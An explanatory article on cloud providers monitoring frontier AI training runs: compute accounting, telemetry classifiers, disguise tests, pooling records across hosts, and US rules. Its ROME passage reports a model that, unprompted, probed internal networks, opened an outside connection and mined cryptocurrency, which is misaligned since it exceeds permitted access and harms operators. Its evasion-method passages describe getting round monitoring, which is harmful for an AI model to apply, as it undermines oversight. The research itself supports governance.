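# Cloud Providers as Monitors of Frontier AI Training Runs, and Their Conflicts of Interest

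## What does it mean for a cloud host to monitor a training run?

Host monitoring of AI training is a proposed form of regulation in which the company that supplies the computing power for a very large AI model would keep records of the work, check some facts about it and, in certain cases, report to a government. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, need tens of thousands of specialised chips to train, and many of the companies that build them rent those chips from a cloud company. The cloud company already meters the hardware for billing.

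Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips in a single data centre for a month and trains a new model on them. A regulator wants to know whether the run took place, how large it was and who was behind it. The developer can report all of this, and the law may require it to, but then the regulator's only source is the company under scrutiny. The owner of the data centre could confirm much of the developer's account without opening any of its files, because the owner knows who signed the contract, how many chips it provided and for how many hours.

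The owner of the data centre in this example is a *host*, a company that owns or operates AI chips and lets others run work on them. Policy papers mostly call a host a "compute provider" or "cloud provider". A *developer* is a company that trains AI models, on a host's chips or its own.

### Measuring a training run

A *training run* is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Software feeds the model a huge body of text, images or other data and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights. Nearly all of that work comes down to multiplication and addition. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a run's size. (The similar-looking FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) A rough estimate takes one line:

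FLOP in the run ≈ number of chips × peak speed of one chip × seconds of running time × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job uses. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, they perform about 0.91 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

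That gap matters because rules on frontier training usually apply above a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation or of chip capacity. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP; the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. In the example, the month's invoice for 72 million chip-hours implies at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only if the chips were never idle. The actual total could therefore fall on either side of the American threshold, and the host could not tell which from the invoice alone. *Compute accounting* means using chip-hours, chip type and utilisation to estimate realistically how much computation the customer used.

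Regulators count FLOP because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and because a high threshold leaves almost every cloud customer alone.

Developers rent because a frontier training cluster needs land, power, cooling and fast network links as well as chips, and all of it must be paid for before the first model comes out. A cloud company can spread that cost over many customers. Methods for splitting a run across distant sites have improved, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that frontier developers still prefer to concentrate their hardware. This preference favours the companies with the largest data centres. The rental is often part of a larger deal. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reported that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered "compute partnerships" with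 large US technology companies.

### Where the proposal came from

Banks must identify their customers before moving money for them. In 2023 Brad Smith of Microsoft, a large cloud company with close financial ties to the developer OpenAI, called for something similar in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) turned the suggestion into a policy design for the US government.

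They worried that Chinese companies barred by American export rules from buying the best AI chips could still rent them. The Commerce Department acted against such rentals only in November 2026, with a rule on "remote access" that the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. They also worried that officials knew little about frontier development at home, where a sudden jump in capability might catch them unprepared.

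Under this scheme, a host with enough chips to take a customer past the threshold would collect the customer's incorporation papers and the names of its directors and real owners, and check them against government registries. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for, then watch for use that didn't fit the answer, such as apparent training by a customer who had said it was only running a finished model. The host would receive alerts when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would immediately report some customers to the government, such as those on sanctions lists or those asking for far more computation than current leading models take. The host would not read the customer's code or data.

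Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light. They argued that most customers use either far less computation than the threshold or clearly more, so few would be close to it. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes well beyond customer checks and describes the host as a *regulatory intermediary*, a private company that helps a regulator by watching, reporting on or refusing service to others. Airlines already do this when they verify passengers' identities and turn some away.

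Heim and colleagues argue for involving the host because self-reporting is weak. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their own large runs and the results of safety tests, but it specified no way to check those reports. In their view, developers also had growing incentives to obscure the facts. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect reports from the operators of large computing clusters too, according to the trade outlet Mobile World Live's *US proposes tougher tech safety reporting rules*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. It describes a system in which the developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the host confirms that notification before releasing the chips.

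A host's records would help a regulator most when a developer doesn't report a training run at all. If the developer reports a figure that is too low, the regulator may become suspicious for other reasons, such as the model's performance. An unreported run leaves the regulator with no figure to question, but the host still has a record of the rental.

### Four roles, and a separate duty to report

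*Governing Through the Cloud* gives hosts four roles. As a securer, a host protects the model and the developer's data with guards, locks, firewalls and barriers between customers. As a record keeper, it keeps information that it mostly already has, such as who rented which chips and when. As a verifier, it compares what the customer declared with what the hardware did. For example, it can check whether a developer's usage is consistent with a claim to have trained several small models, each below the threshold. As an enforcer, it refuses, slows or cuts off service to a customer who has broken a rule. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a host might act on police intelligence about a breach its own checks missed, and because a breach it does find may warrant a milder response than cutting off service.

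Reporting is a duty separate from these roles. A host can keep excellent records and show them to nobody until it receives a warrant, which Heim and colleagues consider appropriate in many cases. For a large training run, they think regulators may want the host to report without waiting for a request. They also suggest that, to protect privacy, hosts might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would disclose much less about law-abiding developers, but it would let the host decide what counts as suspicious. If the host reported nothing, a regulator could not tell whether the developer had complied or the host had been lenient.

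### Four claims, from easier to harder

In a report on the month in the example, a host could state who the customer is, how much computation it used, what kind of job it ran, and what the model can do or whether the developer followed safety rules. These four claims get harder to support in roughly that order.

*Know-your-customer checks* establish who a company's customer is and who owns it. For a famous AI laboratory, they are close to a formality. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training customers of this size are typically large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, and Egan and Heim add that an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team. Front companies are harder to identify, because customers can fake much of the information that hosts collect and a chain of shell companies can hide the real owner. Identity is usually easier to establish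 than the amount of computation, but the reverse may well be true when a customer is determined to deceive.

A host's firmest evidence is of the amount of computation a customer uses. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it "highly difficult or impossible" to alter the billing data, which record the hardware requested and the hours used, but the host writes these records and could alter them itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names as the records' main limitation that they omit chips on a developer's own premises and that nobody adds them up across hosts. A developer who split its computation between two cloud companies might look unremarkable to both. The total also doesn't show the size of a single run, since Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project, with its rounds of trial and refinement, could use two to four times the computation of the training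 itself.

A host uses *workload classification* to infer from outside signals whether a job is training, serving a finished model to users, or something else. The signals come from *telemetry*, the routine readings of power draw, temperature, memory use and network traffic that a host collects to maintain its machines. For example, a cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet all day, whereas most of a training cluster's traffic is between its own machines. Heim and colleagues think classification is likely feasible for very large jobs, but they caution that a customer can disguise the pattern if it accepts some loss of efficiency.

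A host cannot currently verify the last claim. To confirm which data went into a model, or that the developer ran a required safety test, the host would have to look at the customer's code or data, which cloud contracts generally prohibit. Newer chips also offer *confidential computing*, a hardware protection that keeps a customer's code and data unreadable to the host. The same hardware could one day help through *attestation*, in which a chip issues a cryptographically signed statement about its own identity or the software it runs, and the host or regulator checks the signature without seeing anything else. Even this would only prove that certain software ran. The UN board notes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the companies that built them. A host's report can help a regulator decide which developers to question about safety, but the regulator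 needs other sources for the answers.

### Neutral hosts, conflicted hosts and self-hosting

All of this assumes that the host has no reason to distort its report. A *neutral host* neither develops nor sells competing AI and has no financial tie to the customer beyond the rental contract. This standard is demanding, and even a host that meets it would like the customer to renew. A *conflicted host* gains or loses, beyond the rental contract, from what it reports about a customer. If the owner of the data centre in the example also holds shares in the developer, a report that leads to an investigation could lower the value of those shares. If the owner sells a rival model, it may welcome the delay an investigation would cause. The central problem with using hosts as monitors is that the company best placed to watch the run may profit from what it reports or leaves out.

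Heim and colleagues warn that where host and developer are partners or the same firm, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both gain from rapid progress. They call for extra outside scrutiny in such cases and suggest whistleblower schemes, licences for hosts and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. They set aside the wider antitrust questions as beyond the paper's scope, and expected their measures to have only a limited effect on competition because few companies would fall under them. These remarks on competition barely address the harder question for anyone who has to rely on a host's report, which is how ownership ties and rivalry in the cloud market might affect the monitoring.

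In the extreme case, *self-hosting*, a developer trains on hardware that it or its parent company owns and operates. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep records of their own internal use, but left the matter for further research. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal, and that the regulator may have to inspect such data centres directly. Without an inspection, the regulator would be relying on a single company's account of the run, even if that company filed separate reports as developer and host.

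## What can a host measure, and can it recognise a training run?

Even an honest host can report only what its records support, and it keeps those records to bill customers and keep machines running. They show who ordered the chips, how hard the chips worked, and how much data passed between them, but not what the chips were computing. Estimating the size of a run from these records is mostly arithmetic, though one quantity is unknown. Recognising that the job was training is harder, because the host has to infer it from patterns that change with the technology and that a customer can alter.

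### What a host already holds

The most ordinary information a host holds is its customer file. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small hosts and found that they collect names, government-issued identity documents, tax numbers, bank details and the IP addresses people log in from. Banks sometimes go further with a risky client and commission an intelligence report on its ultimate owners. Hosts may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide its identity.

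The billing records are more useful for measuring a run. Whether a customer rents chips by the second or reserves them for months, the host records which machines the customer had, what chips were in them and how long the customer had them. It also meters the data entering and leaving the cluster, and it knows the network layout, meaning which machines can exchange data and how fast. The layout limits what the customer could have done. A hundred thousand chips on one fast network can train a single enormous model, whereas the same number spread over fifty unconnected clusters were more likely doing many separate jobs.

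Hosts also collect telemetry. Most log power draw and the traffic between machines, and some also log readings from inside each machine, such as how busy the chip's processing cores are and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. Six commercial hosts told Heim and colleagues in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that they often use readings like these to understand what customers are running and to tune their services. A chip's built-in performance counters can provide more detail by counting the operations it performs in each number format. Few hosts collect these counts for individual customers, and Heim and colleagues think a host would first have to spell out the practice in its terms of service.

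How much of this a host can collect depends on the kind of rental. Normally the host runs a layer of management software underneath the customer's own and can take readings from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine, and the host controls only the building, the power supply and the network. The host then has difficulty getting readings from the chip's cores and memory, but it can still measure power draw and network traffic from outside the machine. So if the developer in the 100,000-chip example rents bare machines, its host will know the chip-hours exactly and have a decent picture of power and traffic, but it may have no direct measurement of how hard each chip worked.

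### Estimating the size of a run

Compute accounting multiplies the utilisation by the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. This "dense" figure assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Sales material often quotes twice that, which relies on skipping multiplications by zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to frontier training, uses almost the same value as the dense figure. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* puts 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each.

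Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. At full speed for the whole month, 100,000 chips would perform

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At 20% utilisation the total is about 0.5 × 10²⁶, at 40% about 1.0 × 10²⁶ and at 60% about 1.5 × 10²⁶. The run crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ at 39% utilisation, but the invoice doesn't show whether utilisation was that high.

A regulator could set an assumed utilisation rate by rule, so that everyone would at least reach the same number. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one example, which would put this run at 0.87 × 10²⁶ FLOP, below the threshold. Their example also shows how easily such estimates can be wrong. They write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 34% utilisation, that many chips would produce about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and roughly 38,000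 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

The estimate also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly mix formats to save time, so a host that assumes the wrong format can misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. MIRI's proposed definition of a chip cluster accounts for this by also stating capacity in operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so that a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same figure for both formats.

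Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating how much computation a customer used. A "theoretical" estimate uses only the billing data and an assumed utilisation, and serves mainly as an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. An "empirical" estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. The best measurements come from the chip's own operation counters, followed by the flow of data to and from memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to a chip's useful work, though a host that has calibrated a particular model of chip can estimate more accurately from it. Even a good empirical estimate is only an upper limit on the computation used in any one run, because some of the operations may belong to other work.

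The "GPU utilization" reading in Nvidia's standard software is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip can show 95% while it performs at 40% of its peak. A host that put 95% into the formula instead of 40% would report the run in the example as 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice its real size.

A regulator can also compare the host's records with what the developer declares. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text about the length of a short word). Two of these operations process the token and four work out how to adjust the model. Suppose the developer declares a model of one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 10¹²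 × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by the host's ceiling of 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives an implied utilisation of 40%, which is believable. If the developer had declared a third as many tokens, the implied utilisation would be 13%, and the regulator would have good reason to ask what the chips did for the rest of the month. Neither record is conclusive alone, but a developer who wants to understate a run has to account for the chip-hours.

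Rules that count capacity avoid the utilisation problem. The cluster in the example has a peak rate of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the host can work this out from the order form before the job begins. Heim and colleagues want hosts to record the rate as well as the total because a customer's total at one host may look small even when only frontier training would need its rate of use.

### From signals to a verdict

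Accounting shows how much compute a customer used, but not what for. The same 72 million chip-hours could have trained one frontier model or a dozen smaller ones, or run a chatbot service with millions of users. To tell these apart, the host needs workload classification, and Heim and colleagues sketch how a host might set it up.

The host first lists the hardware arrangements it sells that could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. Since hosts tend to specialise, the list may be short. It then runs or simulates known jobs on each arrangement and records the telemetry, labelling each recording with the type of job. From the telemetry it calculates *features*, which are summary numbers such as the average power draw, how much the power fluctuates and whether the fluctuation repeats at regular intervals. A *classifier* then uses these features to identify the type of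 job. It may be a few fixed limits or a statistical program that learns from the labelled examples. In daily operation, the host asks each large customer to declare what it is running, compares the declaration with the classifier's result, and follows up when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out for its tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant load, regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic with the outside world. In earlier experiments, classifiers trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the example jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the examples were tidier than a commercial host's real workload. Heim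 and colleagues also doubted that even a 5% error rate would be tolerable when an error might mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

A classifier can raise a false alarm by labelling other work as training, in which case the host troubles a customer who has done nothing wrong, or it can miss a training run, in which case the regulator never hears of it. If the classifier outputs a probability, its operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold for an alarm, to catch every run, and a host to set a high one, to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A host that wanted to shield a customer could therefore do so by choosing a high threshold, without falsifying anything.

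### Testing a classifier against disguise

In June 2026, Rahman, of MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, published the most thorough public test of whether classification still works when a customer tries to defeat it. They used only nine readings, taken once a second, that every recent Nvidia data-centre chip provides without slowing the job: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. An alternative method that relies on detailed profiling slows the job by a factor of thirteen or more, which no commercial customer would accept.

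The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were using finished models, and 185 were non-AI work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else. Their classifier was a *random forest*, which builds several hundred decision trees from different samples of the examples and combines their votes.

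The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not in its training data. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the examples and then tested on it, the classifier still got more than 99% of undisguised cases right. This matters to a host that has just installed a new generation of hardware. But the classifier needs examples from a range of chips, because versions trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

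Even a low false-alarm rate matters when training is rare. Suppose a host has 1,000 jobs large enough to check, of which 20 are training. At the study's rates, the classifier would catch 19 or 20 of them and also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its alarms would be false. This didn't happen in the study because more than half of the runs there were training. A host that checks only customers with tens of thousands of chips has far fewer jobs to look at and can ask about each alarm. It also has more evidence per job, because the study's rates apply to 30-second stretches of readings and a month contains 86,400 of those. Averaging over them would remove scattered errors, but a job that resembles training from beginning to end would still be flagged.

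A customer can try to make training look like other work, or divide it so that no single record looks large, though this usually makes the run slower or more expensive. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, tested them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it with the disguised runs added to its examples. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they also retrained it without one kind of disguise and tested it on that kind. The ranges below run from the most successful disguise of each round to the least.

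| Round | Caught by the earlier classifier | Caught after retraining on that disguise | Caught with that disguise held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The defender does well against disguises it has seen, and increasingly well against those it hasn't. Results were best when several chips worked together, because traffic between chips gives the classifier more information. That is encouraging for frontier runs, which always use many chips. In the last round, however, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier, and one new disguise got past the classifier more than half the time when it was left out of the retraining.

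Rahman and Tajdari call this last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. It is less far-fetched when the host has a conflict of interest, because a host that owns part of the developer, or belongs to the same corporate group, could give the developer the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their own classifier and its code so that others can try to break it, so a host that used the public version unchanged would start at round five.

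They argue from physics that the defender should eventually win. The rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token in training, but only two when a finished model processes a token, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same text. A customer can spread that energy over time or train less, but it cannot update the model without using extra energy. This seems right, but a host reading a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the job processed, so it cannot see the ratio directly. It has to look for indirect traces, such as how power and memory use move together.

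The experiments were also small. No machine held more than eight chips, and the average run lasted less than three minutes, while the run in the example uses 100,000 chips for a month. It is reasonable to guess that the good results on eight chips carry over to a cluster more than ten thousand times as large, but nobody has published a test of this.

Above all, the results hold only if the readings are genuine. The host can trust readings from an ordinary cloud customer's workload because the customer doesn't control the software that produces them. A customer on bare machines may control that software. The owner of the hardware controls everything, which is why Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an owner would require protections built into the chips. A regulator who receives a host's verdict faces the same problem, because the host owns the hardware. The classifier can help an honest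 host find out what its customer is doing, but it doesn't assure the regulator that the host reported what it found.

### When several hosts each see a part

Classification and accounting both start from one host's records. A host can add up a customer's use across its own data centres without much trouble, but it can't see what the customer does elsewhere. If the developer in the example divided its run equally among four hosts, each would record 0.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, and would truthfully report that no customer had come near the limit.

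Heim and colleagues argue that the small number of large hosts offers some protection against developers splitting a run to evade a threshold. They reason that a new generation of models tends to need about ten times the computation of the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten hosts to stay below the limit at each, and would struggle to find that many suitable hosts. This argument holds for runs far above the threshold, but not for a run that only just exceeds it, like the one in the example.

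Seferis and Fist propose that hosts pool their records. Their paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), argues that detection follows from a set of assumptions, and it contains no experiment. They assume that fewer than ten hosts can support frontier training, that these hosts check their customers' identities and keep the records described above, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name.

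Each host would first sort its jobs into three groups by a deliberately crude rule. A job counts as training if the customer says it is, or if it exceeds all three limits on total computation, the rate of computation and the speed of the links between machines. An undeclared job over only one or two of these limits counts as "potentially training", and one over none counts as something else. Seferis and Fist prefer this rule to a finely tuned classifier because a customer disguising a training run can add other activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

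The second step covers all of a customer's jobs that might be training. The central body would add up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging large amounts of data. If the combined total or rate exceeded the limit, it would mark the customer for inspection. In the four-host example, it would see four medium-sized jobs under one code with heavy traffic between them, and they would add up to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

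Seferis and Fist count the scheme as a success if it forces an evader to take three years or more to train a model, since the rest of the field will have moved on by then. They don't claim that it would make evasion impossible. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, and they assume that no developer would wait longer than about 18 months for a model.

The crude rule would flag many customers who are not training frontier models. Because small pieces can add up to a large run, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation pass that mark in 29 days. The limit on the rate would also have to be low, because spreading 10²⁶ FLOP over three years requires only about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which some 2,700 H100s can supply. Plenty of companies that only serve finished models rent on this scale.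 Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but a limit this low would flag many others. Rahman and Tajdari think the scheme needs a dependable classifier at each host. They seem to be right, because without one the inspectors would spend much of their time on customers who were not training anything.

Pooling also works only if the hosts can tell that they share a customer. If a developer rented from four hosts through seemingly unrelated shell companies, the central body would not know to add the four records together unless traffic between the jobs revealed the link. Hosts compete with one another, and Heim and colleagues warn that exchanging details about customers' training runs is commercially sensitive and could raise antitrust problems. This is a reason to send the records to a public body rather than to rival hosts.

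Seferis and Fist say their method would fail outright if the separate parts of a training run needed to exchange almost no data. The experiments they knew of had cut communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters on 32 chips, and they thought it unclear whether the technique would work at the frontier. By May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treated frontier-scale training on scattered hardware as a real possibility. Even perfect pooling covers only the hosts that take part, so chips that a developer owns appear in the total only if the developer reports them.

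### What confidential computing hides

Customers have good reasons to hide their code and data from the host, since a frontier model is valuable and the host may sell a competing one. Confidential computing does this with a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area inside the processor. Code and data are readable only inside it, so even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only encrypted material. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

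Sealing the processor hides the training data, the program, the model's weights and whatever users type into the finished model, but not the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours or the electricity used. The host's switches still carry the traffic, so the host can measure how much data passes between machines and in and out of the building, even if it cannot read it. Compute accounting from billing records and workload classification from power and traffic therefore work as before.

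A host is less certain to keep access to readings taken inside the machine, which include the nine signals in the telemetry study. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that very detailed telemetry can reveal something about the data being processed, and a feature designed to keep the host's software out may reasonably block such readings too. A regulator who wants both strong confidentiality and good classification may have to decide explicitly which readings the host can still see.

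American privacy law seems to draw a similar line. People lose some constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, and *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that this rule may apply to usage figures but not to encrypted content.

### Training that doesn't look like training

Almost everything so far concerns *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Thresholds and classifiers were designed around pre-training because it used to take nearly all the computation. Developers now put much more work into later stages, especially *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, software scores the attempts, and further training makes successful behaviour more likely.

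*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a joint team at Alibaba, describes how the team trained ROME, a model that writes and runs software. Alibaba is a Chinese company that runs one of the world's largest clouds and also develops AI. Each cycle of reinforcement learning had three stages. The model generated long series of actions in a simulated computer, a program scored the results, and the chips updated the model's weights. The first stage, known as *rollout*, is the same kind of work that a finished model does for its users. According to earlier research cited in the report, rollout often makes up about 70% of the total cost of reinforcement learning.

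To a host, most of a reinforcement learning job looks like a model serving users. The load also varies. In Alibaba's system, all the chips first generate attempts, then some switch briefly to updating the weights before switching back. The model also exchanges data with up to tens of thousands of simulated computers, whereas a pre-training cluster has little outside traffic. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to be recognisable partly by its steady load and little outside traffic, but reinforcement learning makes both signs unreliable. The telemetry study doesn't address this problem, because its list of ordinary training runs includes pre-training and several kinds of fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

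Adding up a model's total compute is a different problem, because the host of a later stage has no record of the earlier ones. Training can start from an existing model, as ROME's did from Alibaba's Qwen3. A developer might pre-train a model with 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one host and add 0.1 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning at another a few months later. The finished model would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither host would have recorded a run that large. If the law counts only pre-training, the second stage is left out, even though it may be the one that teaches the model to act on its own. Seferis and Fist note that anyone can remove the safety training from an openly released model for very little money, and no plausible compute threshold would be low enough to cover this.

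### Security logs as evidence

During the same project, Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations that the developers had missed. The violations came from the ROME team's training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting about them early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team took it for an ordinary security incident, perhaps a wrong setting or an intruder.

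The violations kept coming back at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own records of the training, and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started these actions itself, although no task had asked for them. In one case it had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have allowed remote control of the server. In another it had used some of the rented chips to mine cryptocurrency. (A host that counted those chip-hours as training would have overstated the run.)

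The firewall log was useful evidence because it recorded each violation automatically, with a timestamp, before anyone knew what the violations meant, and without reading the model or its data. *Let It Flow* states that the first sign of trouble came from these security alerts, not from the training curves the developers were watching. A host that kept such logs and had to hand them over after an incident could give investigators a timeline that the developer had not written.

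But the log did not show what caused the traffic. Experts with full access to the servers began with the wrong explanation, and found the right one only by comparing the firewall log with the training records. They could do this because one corporate group ran both the cloud and the training. An independent host would have had only the firewall log, and might well have concluded that a server had been hacked and closed the case. A host in the same group as the developer can have both sets of records, but it also has the strongest reason not to disclose them. Alibaba's team chose to publish. Its account is the only one available, and it gives neither dates nor the number of incidents.

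The model set off the firewall alarm by breaking network rules, not by being trained. Ordinary pre-training breaks no such rules, so a clean security log is not evidence that a cluster wasn't used for pre-training.

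## What does the law require hosts to check or report?

As of December 2026, US export law could require a data centre abroad to find out who owned its customers, but no federal rule required hosts in the United States to report training runs. A 2024 federal proposal would have required US hosts to report runs by foreign customers, and a California bill that year would have required them to keep records on American customers too, but neither took effect.

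### The first American attempts

American duties for cloud companies began as a way to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for their attacks. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the idea to AI in October 2023. It called for developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, for owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, and for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks.

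The owners' duty applied to clusters with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, but the order didn't specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. The 100,000 H100s in the running example peak at 9.9 × 10¹⁹ with 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which is over it.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a way to carry out the cloud provisions of both orders. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to set up programmes to verify who their customers were, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. A company that knew of a foreign customer's training run would have had 15 days to report it, according to an analysis by Tim Fist presented in Welch's *Can BIS Control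 the Cloud?* (2024). The report would have covered the customer's identity and means of payment, the amount of computation, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's weights. Commerce could also have ordered companies to cut off a customer, or a whole country, with a record of malicious use.

The proposal was vague about which training runs counted. It described the models as having at least tens of billions of parameters and capabilities that could aid malicious activity online, but it gave no figure in FLOP, and a host cannot see what a model can do. Fist thought Commerce would need a compute threshold, because nobody has a better way to define such models before they exist. He also pointed out that a French laboratory might not want its American host tracking what it was building, since the host would often be a direct competitor.

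California's legislature went further with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill dealt mainly with developers but had a section on companies that operate computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill (roughly, one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million), the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would also have needed the ability to shut the customer's work down promptly. The operator would have had to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. These duties would have applied to both foreign and American customers.

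President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The customer checks rested on his own 2021 order, so they kept their basis, but they didn't become law. In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. It thought most providers probably collected some of this information anyway, especially from large customers.

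### What the industry has supported and opposed

Cloud companies have been more willing to check who their customers are than what they are doing. Microsoft publicly supported know-your-customer rules for AI computing in May 2023. *Compute Monitoring* describes how easily customers could evade identity checks, citing comments that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, filed in October 2021, when Commerce was gathering views on the first order. An attacker can use false papers or shell companies, or buy access to an account that has already passed the checks. Fist added in 2024 that anyone who can pay for a frontier run can pay for a convincing false identity.

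Looking at customers' work is more sensitive because the large hosts have sold their services partly on a promise not to. Amazon's terms let it use or disclose customer content only with the customer's consent or when the law compels it to, and Microsoft says it gives no government a way around its encryption. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means. This seems to conflict with what six hosts told Heim and colleagues, which was that they often use telemetry to understand their customers' work. Perhaps the companies mean only that they don't read the content.

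### The November 2026 rule

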